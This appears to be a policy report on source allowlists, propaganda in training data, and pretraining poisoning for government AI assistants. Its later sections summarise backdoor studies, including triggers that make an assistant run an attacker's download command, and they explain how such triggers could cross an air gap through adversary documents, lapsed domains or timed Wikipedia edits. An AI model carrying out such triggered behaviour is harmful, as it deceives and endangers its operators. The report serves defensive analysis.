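The least restrictive design lets the assistant search the open web and has a person check the answer before anyone uses it. CANChat, an assistant for Canadian public servants, can search the web, and the Government of Canada's *Using CANChat* tells staff to read guidance on responsible use first. In practice, the person who asked is left to check the answer. Caddy, which a British government team built with the charity Citizens Advice, has a stricter check in which a supervisor approves a draft before the adviser uses it. But Caddy reads only trusted sources, so neither tool combines open search with a second person's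 approval. Approval also takes time. Stanford Law School describes supervisors as a bottleneck and notes that some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves.

### A trial of both approaches in Iceland

The most direct comparison comes from Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The foreign ministry funds it, but it is editorially independent. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI version of the service before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

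The team used AI to write 287 questions from material in the public debate, then had Google's Gemini answer each one twice. In one mode, Gemini was limited to about 670 articles that experts wrote for the service between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the open web with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites.

Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, some more than once, for a total of 551 reviews. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it answered the question and whether its facts were accurate. Separately, they flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

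Open search answered the question in 91.5% of reviews and the archive in 48.5%. When the question was answered, the facts were accurate 85% of the time with open search and 89% with the archive, a difference that could easily be chance. Multiplying these figures suggests that, in 100 reviews, open search would answer about 78 questions accurately and the archive about 43.

| Outcome | Archive | Open search |
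|---|---|---|
| Answered the question accurately | 43 | 78 |
| Answered the question with inaccurate facts | 5 | 14 |
| Did not answer the question | 52 | 9 |

(Rounding makes the last column add up to 101.)

In 87% of the archive's answers that missed the question, the model wrote that the service's material was insufficient, as its instructions required, rather than giving a wrong answer.

Compared with the archive, open search gave about 35 more accurate answers per 100 and about 8 more inaccurate ones. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm, open search is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer probably does less harm than that to a citizen reading about fisheries policy, but it could do far more to a commander deciding whether to board a ship.

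An accurate answer can also rest on a source the service could not defend. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of web answers and 6% of archive answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date, whereas they could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers complained most often about partisan outlets and opinion pieces.

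Good writing did not indicate good sources. Web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others and kept to the point about as often. But reviewers judged only 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others.

The ratings are somewhat unreliable. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and those reviewers agreed 66% of the time about whether the answer addressed the question and 76% of the time about its factual accuracy. AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.83 for whether an answer kept to an appropriate scope to 0.29 for whether it was publishable. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, which is too few to measure agreement on flags. Reviewers could also see which mode had produced each answer. These faults are unlikely to explain the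 43-point gap in coverage, but they could easily account for the small differences in accuracy.

Listing trusted sites in the model's instructions had little effect on its citations. In a separate test, the team ran the questions once with the list and once without it. Listed sites received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without. A service that wants its source tiers to affect citations should enforce them in the search software instead of relying on instructions to the model.

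### When the corpus already holds the answer

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains from curation. They asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. They scored the models with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings.

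Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited anything. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised scores by 233% on average, and the best reached 0.90.

This test was close to a best case for curation. The collection held PolitiFact's article on every claim, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time. So the models could do well by copying the verdict. An intelligence service's files rarely contain the verdict on a new question, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news.

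Canada's comparison is cruder. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a product manager says ChatGPT was about 56% accurate on a standard set of questions, while his team claims more than 90% for AI Answers. He didn't say which ChatGPT model was tested or how many questions were used, and the team was comparing its own product with a rival.

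### From public services to intelligence work

An official page usually settles a question about public services, such as when a tax is due. The Open Data Institute could therefore test chatbots on more than 22,000 invented questions of the kind citizens ask by comparing the answers with GOV.UK. Intelligence services lack this advantage because no website can settle a question such as how many missiles a hostile state has, and the government that knows the number may lie about it.

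The Icelandic trial is closer to intelligence work, since the subject was contested and good material in Icelandic is scarce. But the researchers were not testing deception. Reviewers flagged pages that looked partisan, amateurish or poorly referenced, and a competent forger would avoid all three faults, so the 35% figure could miss the most dangerous pages. The archive's score is probably too pessimistic, because its articles were 13 years old and a service that adds reports every day should leave fewer questions unanswered.

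The direction of the trade-off should still carry over, since it follows from how much each design can read. A problem the reviewers had in judging sources should carry over too. One of them objected to a page as a source of facts but thought the same page very suitable elsewhere as evidence of what the public was saying. An allowlist that only approves or rejects whole sites can't make this distinction, which also applies to the Russian Defence Ministry's page on Volnoye.

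### What an approved list misses

Approved material goes out of date while it remains approved. The Department for Business and Trade's *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026) warns that AI bots pick up outdated information from GOV.UK. During Canada's third trial, the employment department found old instructions for submitting forms on its own site, because staff who reviewed the assistant's answers noticed faults in the source pages.

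Other material is missing altogether. Stanford Law School notes that Caddy's trusted sources were not always comprehensive on specialised welfare and debt cases. In Iceland, the archive lacked answers to 59% of the questions about positions in the current debate, which had moved on since 2013. An intelligence service's approved sources are likely to have the same gaps, because analysts mostly ask about what is changing.

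A search that finds nothing can also mislead. If an assistant that read only five sites reports no sign of a harbour closing, the reader may take this as evidence that the harbour is open. AI Answers handles this well. When it finds nothing, it replies that the answer was not found on Government of Canada websites, so the user knows where it looked.

The most serious loss for an intelligence service is early warning, because an allowlist excludes every new source until someone vets it. One Icelandic reviewer flagged a news site because they had never heard of it, but noted that its information seemed correct. Excluding that site would have lost little, since the archive had an article with similar information. But when a village clinic is the first to post about an unknown illness, no approved source has the story yet.

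An allowlist also approves an address, but the content at that address can change. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use, warns that anyone can buy a web domain after its owner lets it lapse. The buyer controls the material that existing links point to. An attacker could buy enough lapsed domains to tamper with many collections of web data for about $1,000, and with one image collection for as little as $60. An allowlist that nobody reviews has the same weakness.

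Sites that accept contributions can carry untrustworthy content even when their owners are honest. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time an edit to be copied before anyone corrects it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The Icelandic news site Vísir, which the public rates as politically independent, also publishes opinion pieces from readers, and every flag for untrustworthiness on the site concerned one of those pieces. A list that approves whole domains would let in the opinion pieces along with the news.

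NSA and its partners are sceptical of lists of approved sources for data scraped from the open web, and call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many websites. This stops an attacker who controls one site, but not a network of many sites such as Pravda.

### The upkeep of a corpus

Someone has to maintain the sources the assistant is allowed to read. The May 2025 guidance, from six agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, deals mostly with training data, but much of its advice also suits a document store. The table applies that advice to a notice from a port authority.

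| Task | What the service does | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Check the source | Confirms that the port authority issued the notice, looks for errors, and signs the file on entry | A false notice that the authority really issued |
| Checksum | Stores the file's hash and recalculates it when software reads the file | An error that was there from the start |
| Signed update | Has whoever corrects the notice sign the new version, and keeps the old one | A mistake or lie by someone with the right to sign |
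| Tracking of changes | Records each change in a signed log that allows only additions | Events at the port that nobody has reported |
| Check for drift | Compares new inputs and answers with earlier ones | A slant that someone introduces slowly |
| Deletion | Removes the notice when it is no longer relevant | Copies in finished reports |

Drift means that a system's inputs gradually stop resembling those its developers built it for. The guidance suggests that slow changes in performance usually point to drift and abrupt ones to an attack. That rule is weak for intelligence work, because a war can change the inputs overnight and a patient adversary can work slowly. For a document store, a simpler signal is the share of questions the assistant can't answer. If Evrópuvefur had measured this every year since 2013, a rising share would have shown that the archive was falling behind the debate.

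Deleting material conflicts with keeping a log of changes. The guidance recommends databases that allow only additions where feasible, but accepts that owners may need to delete old material. A service can remove an expired notice from the search index so that the assistant no longer retrieves it, but keep the entry and its hash in a separate archive. An investigator could then still find which version an old assessment relied on.

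### One question under two designs

Suppose an analyst asks two assistants every morning whether a foreign navy has closed a certain harbour. The first is allowed to read only the port authority, the transport ministry and three news agencies. The second searches the open web and lists reports from unknown sources under the heading "unverified".

An unknown account on a fishing forum reports that patrol boats are turning ships away. The port authority's 12-day-old page still lists the harbour as open. The allowlist assistant answers that the harbour is open according to that page, and that none of its five sources reports a closure. The open-search assistant gives the same answer and adds the forum post under "unverified".

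To see which is better, suppose the navy closes the harbour on 20 mornings out of 1,000. Someone posts about half of these closures before any approved source reports them. On 1% of the mornings when the harbour is open, someone posts a false report of a closure by mistake. If an adversary starts planting posts, false reports appear on 10% of the mornings when the harbour is open.

| | Allowlist | Open search, honest mistakes only | Open search, planted posts |
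|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings of real closures | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 98 |
| Chance that a warning is true | No warnings | 50% | 9% |

If the only false posts are honest mistakes, the post should raise the analyst's estimate from 2% to 50%, which is a good reason to order a satellite image. The allowlist would have kept her at 2% that morning. Once the adversary is planting posts, the same post raises her estimate only to 9%. Ordering an image may still be worthwhile if images are cheap, but anyone who acts on the post alone will be wrong about nine times out of ten.

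The unverified report is therefore a useful reason to investigate, but it is dangerous to treat it as a finding. A service can get most of the benefit of both designs by answering from the allowlist and showing unlisted reports in a separate box. The label checks described earlier could then keep those reports out of checked assessments.

### Who chooses the sources?

Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in the people who maintain it, which they consider uncomfortable for a public body. Officials in a foreign ministry might approve the sources they already read, which tend to share the ministry's assumptions. The minister would then hear her own department's view from an assistant that seems to have reached it independently.

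The Icelandic list, which came from a fact-checking project and is printed in full in the paper, shows how a slant can arise unintentionally. It classes the website of European Movement Ireland, which promotes Ireland's ties with the EU, as a reputable news outlet, although the model is instructed not to use advocacy groups as evidence for facts. It also leaves out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Almost anyone could complain about that omission, and an opponent of EU membership could fairly complain about the inclusion of European Movement Ireland.

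Critics can make these complaints only because the researchers published the list, which is a good argument for publishing such lists. But if an intelligence service published its list, adversaries would learn which sites to hack and which lapsed domains to buy. The service could instead show the list to a parliamentary committee or an inspector general.

A log of what the list excluded would also help an inspector. The software could run some questions through open search as well and record the pages that the list blocked. The inspector might then notice, for example, that nearly all the blocked pages on a border dispute came from one country's press. However, an outside search company would see those questions, so the service could do this only for questions that are not secret.

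Regularly comparing the assistant's answers with those from open search would show whether the exclusions change them. The Icelandic trial is a cheap model for this. Its 551 reviews, at about €10.45 each, would have cost roughly €5,800 in fees. An intelligence service would pay more for cleared analysts, and should hide from them which design produced each answer while they judge its content.

Open search also selects sources, so it is not a neutral standard for comparison. In the main Icelandic trial, the news outlets that the model cited had audiences to the right of the population, and none of the 287 web answers cited RÚV. When the same model answered the same questions in a later test of the trusted list, the slant disappeared and RÚV received 50 citations both with the list and without it. The researchers had changed only the citation format, and a few days had passed. Without a list,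 the search engine and the model's developer determine which sources are used, and the selection can change without the government noticing. An approved list at least has an owner whom critics can ask to explain it.

The people who judge sources need scrutiny too. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that critics might see their reviewers, chosen for their knowledge of European affairs, as pro-EU. The outlet with the most flags was Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes membership. The reviewers may have been right about it, but a second panel with different politics would make the judgement easier to defend. If both panels reject a source, the service has a strong case for excluding it. If only one does, the service could keep the source and label it as disputed.

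## What can still be wrong with an air-gapped model trained on the open web?

Even if a service vets every document in its store and disconnects its network from the internet, its assistant will still answer partly from weights that a company trained on unvetted web text. The air gap also doesn't keep out the foreign material that staff bring in on purpose. The table separates four problems such a model can have. One is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase.

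| Problem | What the air gap changes | What it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| False or slanted claims learned in pretraining | Propaganda published later can't reach the weights | The model keeps the claims it has learned, and has no live search to contradict them |
| A learned sense of which sources sound credible | The model can't learn that an outlet has changed hands | The model applies old reputations to every document staff bring in |
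| Backdoors | Hidden commands can't contact an outside server | Collected material can contain the trigger, and a wrong answer needs no connection |
| Knowledge that stops at the training cut-off | The assistant can't look up recent events | The model may describe an old situation as the current one |

### Propaganda in the training text

The Pravda network's pages also appear in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use to build training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found them there, along with pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China news sites. Developers filter the archive before training, so a page in Common Crawl hasn't necessarily reached any model.

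In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined CulturaX, an open training dataset that had already been through such filtering. They searched its Chinese part for long runs of words shared with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

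Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed about seven in eight matches. The other documents had presumably copied the text.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages by web address in FineWeb, another open training dataset. State media sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, which is close to 12% of Waight's 1.64%, though the two teams used different datasets and definitions. The share was much higher in languages with little other web text.

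| Language | Pages from state or public media | Share of those from state-controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

"Controlled" doesn't mean hostile to the West. The database behind these labels also puts American government broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, in this group.

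### Does it change the answers?

Waight and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They gave copies of it extra pretraining on scripted state news, on unscripted state news about similar subjects and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web text, then gave every copy the same English tuning. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country.

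Each copy received only one kind of text, whereas companies train models on propaganda mixed with a great deal of other text. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a commercial model.

The team could not retrain commercial models, so it tested them indirectly. It gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state text, and they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. This suggests that the models had seen the text in training.

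The team then put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the unlabelled answers, all translated into one language, and judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. An AI judge gave similar results on real users' questions. The gap was also wider in larger models. The AI judge chose the Chinese-prompted answer 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus, compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet.

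The team also looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

Other explanations are possible. Chinese writers may praise China without any direction from the state, and developers may tune their models less thoroughly in some languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which compares models by language and by region of origin, says that a developer's region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation rules, and that these influences are hard to separate. The best evidence for state control as a cause is that scripted articles had more effect than unscripted articles about similar events. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but together the studies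 make a reasonably strong case.

An analyst can check for this kind of slant by asking the same question in two languages, but the check can miss a model that is slanted in both. When a member of the team repeated the comparison on newer models, most were even more favourable to China in Chinese, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable in both languages. It is therefore also worth asking a second model from a different country.

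### Outdated reputations

Earlier tests showed that models judge a news site largely by what they learned about its name in training. An air-gapped assistant judges the press cuttings and cables in its store the same way, but it can't check online whether an outlet has changed since then. In 2025, the database that Li and colleagues used moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from "independent" to "controlled". A model whose training data ended in 2024 would miss that change.

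The mix of outlets that models learn from has also shifted. Among English pages from state and public media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise comes partly from the database's recent relabelling, but the share still rose from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels.

Most of the change comes from independent outlets disappearing from the data. State and public media together fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these shares shows that controlled outlets grew only slightly, from 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent public broadcasters such as the BBC fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp drop since 2024 to publishers who told web crawlers to stay away. A newer model may therefore have learned mostly from controlled outlets how a national broadcaster writes. It is unknown whether this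 makes the model more likely to accept their claims.

Li and colleagues gave models news articles before asking them about territorial disputes. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. An intelligence service's store will contain many such articles, because analysts need to know what foreign governments are saying. The service should therefore attach its own source grades to them, even though models don't always give grades the right weight.

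### Backdoors before 2025

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. That much text would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, 2024) showed that backdoors could survive the safety training meant to remove bad behaviour, and that they were more likely to survive in larger models. But the researchers had inserted the backdoors deliberately after pretraining, so the paper didn't show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor through the web.

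Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after tuning. The simplest attack, which made the model produce nonsense, persisted even at 0.001%. For the largest models, however, even 0.1% of the training data is a very large amount of text for an attacker to plant.

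### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of a model's training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

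The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. This behaviour was harmless, and they could measure it without tuning the model first. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

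The researchers scored the attack using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the amount an attacker would need if the poison had to make up 0.1% of the training text.

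| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make the poisoned documents less effective. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. Another is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, larger training sets help the attacker, because they draw on more web pages where the attacker can plant the same few hundred.

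In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Similar-looking triggers rarely set off the backdoor.

The third experiment is relevant to governments that tune models on their own files. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but to comply when a trigger followed the request. Even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

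### What the study did not show

Souly and colleagues didn't try to get their documents into a real company's training data, where filters might have removed them. They also didn't check whether the gibberish backdoor survived tuning. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and they say that more complex behaviour may take more data.

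The study undermines the older assurance that a model trained on trillions of words is too big for one person to poison. But Anthropic's summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", so the study doesn't support the claim that 250 web pages could make a government's assistant give false answers about missiles.

### Harmful behaviour and survival through tuning

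In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed two of these gaps. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then tuned the models in three clean rounds into assistants that operate a computer. When a trigger appeared, the backdoor made the assistant run a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in front of the assistant. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which the user's own request might include. They gave the assistant each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it produced the command at least once.

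| Model size (parameters) | Success with an ordinary trigger | Success with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The assistant could have had only about an 8% average chance of misbehaving per attempt and still produced the 92.7%. But an assistant that handles thousands of requests a day gives an attacker many attempts.

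These results took far more than 250 poisoned documents, since 0.1% of this training set is about 500,000 of the short documents the team used. In a single training run with only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A harmful action that has to survive tuning therefore seems to need much more poison than a simple behaviour tested straight after pretraining. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough.

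Hu and colleagues also can't say whether harmful actions depend on the number of documents or on their share of the training data, because all their models were trained on the same amount of text. They found that larger models were more vulnerable at every setting. If that trend continues, the leading models would be at greater risk, but no one has published a test at full scale.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating whether text planted to poison a model survives web crawling and filtering. They conclude that an attacker could plant text in public discussion areas on other people's web pages, and so may not need to control a site.

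*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how poisoned data damages a model's general performance. Performance on clean text gets steadily worse as the poisoned share of the training data grows, so a backdoor that needs only a tiny share can leave general performance almost untouched.

### How a trigger crosses the air gap

An attacker could trigger a backdoor in an air-gapped assistant without typing anything into it, because an intelligence service feeds its assistant text written by adversaries, such as intercepted messages, captured documents, speeches and state news. A one-way gateway lets all of this text in, including any trigger phrase, because the phrase isn't malicious code. An adversary who had planted a backdoor could put the phrase in a press release and expect foreign analysts to load it into their systems.

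If a backdoor has an ordinary trigger, such as the name of a ministry or a weapon, analysts will supply it themselves. Hu and colleagues found that their ordinary trigger worked about as well on file paths absent from the poisoned documents as on those that appeared in them.

If the model on the secret network is a copy of a commercial one, as a former US official told CNN, an attacker with an account could also test a trigger on the public version before using it. Extra tuning for the government might make the secret copy respond differently, though.

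The air gap limits some of the damage. The command that Hu and colleagues planted has to download a program from the internet, so it would fail on an isolated network, as would a hidden instruction to send out secrets. But an advisor can still do harm through its answers. A backdoor that made it play down troop movements whenever a certain phrase appeared would work without a connection.

No study described here has planted a backdoor of that kind. Gibberish, a switch to German and a set command are all fixed responses, while a misleading assessment has to fit the question and the other documents. Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether an attacker can plant behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string. Governments should treat such a backdoor as a serious but undemonstrated possibility.

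### Knowledge that stops at the cut-off

Without live search, an air-gapped model may name a minister who has since resigned, or describe a collapsed ceasefire as still in force, as confidently as it states anything else.

The cut-off can also differ by language. The English part of the FineWeb data that Li and colleagues used runs to mid-2025, but the part for other languages stops in mid-2024. A model trained on both would be a year more out of date in Belarusian than in English, and a single cut-off date on the seller's information sheet would not show this.

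A current document store helps only with subjects it covers. The service can give the assistant today's date, show the date of each passage, and require a stored document to support any statement about the present. It can also keep a list of facts that have changed since the training cut-off, such as changes of government, and test the assistant on them.

Replacing the model would update its knowledge, but the new model would have learned from newer web text, which may contain newer propaganda or poisoned data. An older model can't have learned anything published after its cut-off, and the service may have tested it for a year. The service should rerun its tests on each new model and keep the old one for comparison.

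### Filtering text before training

The most direct remedy is to remove bad text before a model learns from it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data and cites a Latvian regulator's list of restricted domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state on certain subjects. Web pages on those subjects will mostly repeat the official position, even when ordinary people wrote them.

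Topic filters can catch copies that a list of sites would miss, but they also remove honest writing on the same subjects. An intelligence service has another reason to be cautious, because a model that has never read Russian propaganda may be worse at recognising it. To measure a filter's effects, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it, then compare the two versions' slant and ability.

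Backdoors are harder to filter out, because a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. The table shows what share of the poison a filter would have to catch to leave no more than 100.

| Poisoned documents planted | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
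| 100,000 | 99.9% |

An attacker can easily plant more documents, so the filter has to keep improving. Planted documents are also hard to recognize. Hu and colleagues got their best results with ones that resembled ordinary technical writing, and they conclude that filters would need to be almost perfect.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean model, and never produced the harmful command on a standard set of clean prompts. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work, because similar-looking phrases rarely set off the backdoor in the German experiment.

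Hu and colleagues recommend checking what the assistant does instead of searching for the trigger. Software can hold back risky commands until a person approves them, whatever caused the model to issue them. This suits an assistant that runs commands or sends email, but a misleading paragraph contains no command for the software to block.

To test an advisor, the service could run its archive of adversary documents through two models from different developers on an isolated machine and look for answers that differ sharply. This has a fair chance of exposing an ordinary trigger, because the archive probably contains it. But the archive won't contain a rare trigger that the adversary has saved for a crisis. The comparison also fails if both models were trained on the same poisoned pages, which is possible because many developers use the same web archives.

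### Tracing answers and using documented models

If a developer publishes its training data, software can search the data for passages that share long runs of words with a model's answer. Waight and colleagues did a version of this when they matched state articles to CulturaX. With commercial models, they could only test whether the models had memorised certain phrases.

Even with open data, tracing finds copied wording more easily than paraphrase, and a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. The match leads to the page where the text appeared, which may not belong to the original author. In the Chinese data, most matches would have led to sites that weren't known government or news outlets.

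Tracing is most useful once a service has found something suspicious. If analysts discover that a certain phrase makes the assistant behave oddly, they can search the training data for all the documents that contain it and learn whether someone planted them. Fixing the model is harder, and Waight and colleagues cite research showing that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model.

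With a fully documented model, a government could also find out when in training the model began to behave badly. Pythia's developers, for example, published their code and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, which let Souly and colleagues resume training from the halfway point. Open data can still be contaminated, as the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX show. The models in these poisoning experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues note that leading models are orders of magnitude larger. A service that insisted on a fully documented model would probably have to accept a weaker one for some tasks.

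### National models trained on vetted text

A government that trained its own model only on text it had checked would soon run out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 7,000 working years to read them once. Checkers would have to approve whole publishers or archives instead of individual documents, so a bad document from an approved publisher would get into the training data.

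A smaller collection means a smaller model. Suppose a national library supplied 75,000 vetted books of 100,000 words each, or about 10 billion tokens. By the same rule, that would be enough for a model with 500 million parameters, smaller than the smallest model in the 250-document study. The rule is about efficiency, so the government could train a larger model on the same books, but with diminishing returns. It could also tune a web-trained model on the books, but that would bring back the exposures it wanted to avoid.

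Like an approved source list, the choice of training text would also reflect the views of the people who made it. A model trained on official documents and approved newspapers would learn its own government's account of a border dispute, much as Llama 2 learned the Chinese government's account of China's political system from scripted articles. For most services, a vetted national model would be more useful as a second opinion on a commercial model's answers than as a replacement.

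## What must sellers disclose about training data when governments buy AI models?

A government that buys a web-trained model has to ask the seller what the model learned from, because it can't determine this from the weights. The seller could describe the training data, or only the instructions and filters it added later. American purchasing rules focus on the instructions and filters and don't require a list of training data. The White House rules also exempt the secret systems where an error could do the most harm. The European Union and California require public summaries of training data, but a summary is too coarse to reveal a few hundred planted pages.

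### The two White House memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, has issued two memos on buying AI. Memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), only encourages agencies to obtain documentation that explains a system. It puts more weight on testing. Contracts must let the agency keep evaluating a system after buying it, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it should use test data that resembles what the system will meet in use and that the seller cannot see.

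An agency can use hidden test data to check a model without relying on the seller's own account. It could test whether the model can correctly name who governs a country this month, or whether it repeats a known false claim. Such tests would probably still miss a backdoor.

OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The order set two principles for language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

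Agencies must ask every seller for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- "model, system, and/or data cards", which are short documents describing a model, a product built on it, or a dataset
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Because OMB joins its list of documents with "and/or", a seller can meet the minimum by supplying a model card and no data card. OMB notes that few sellers produce all three documents. A model card usually summarises the training process, but OMB sets no level of detail, so a phrase such as "publicly available web text" might be all the buyer learns about the data.

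OMB wants agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can end a contract for default if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Materiality is also a test under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a company that lies to get paid. A seller could therefore owe far more for a false data card than for a missing one.

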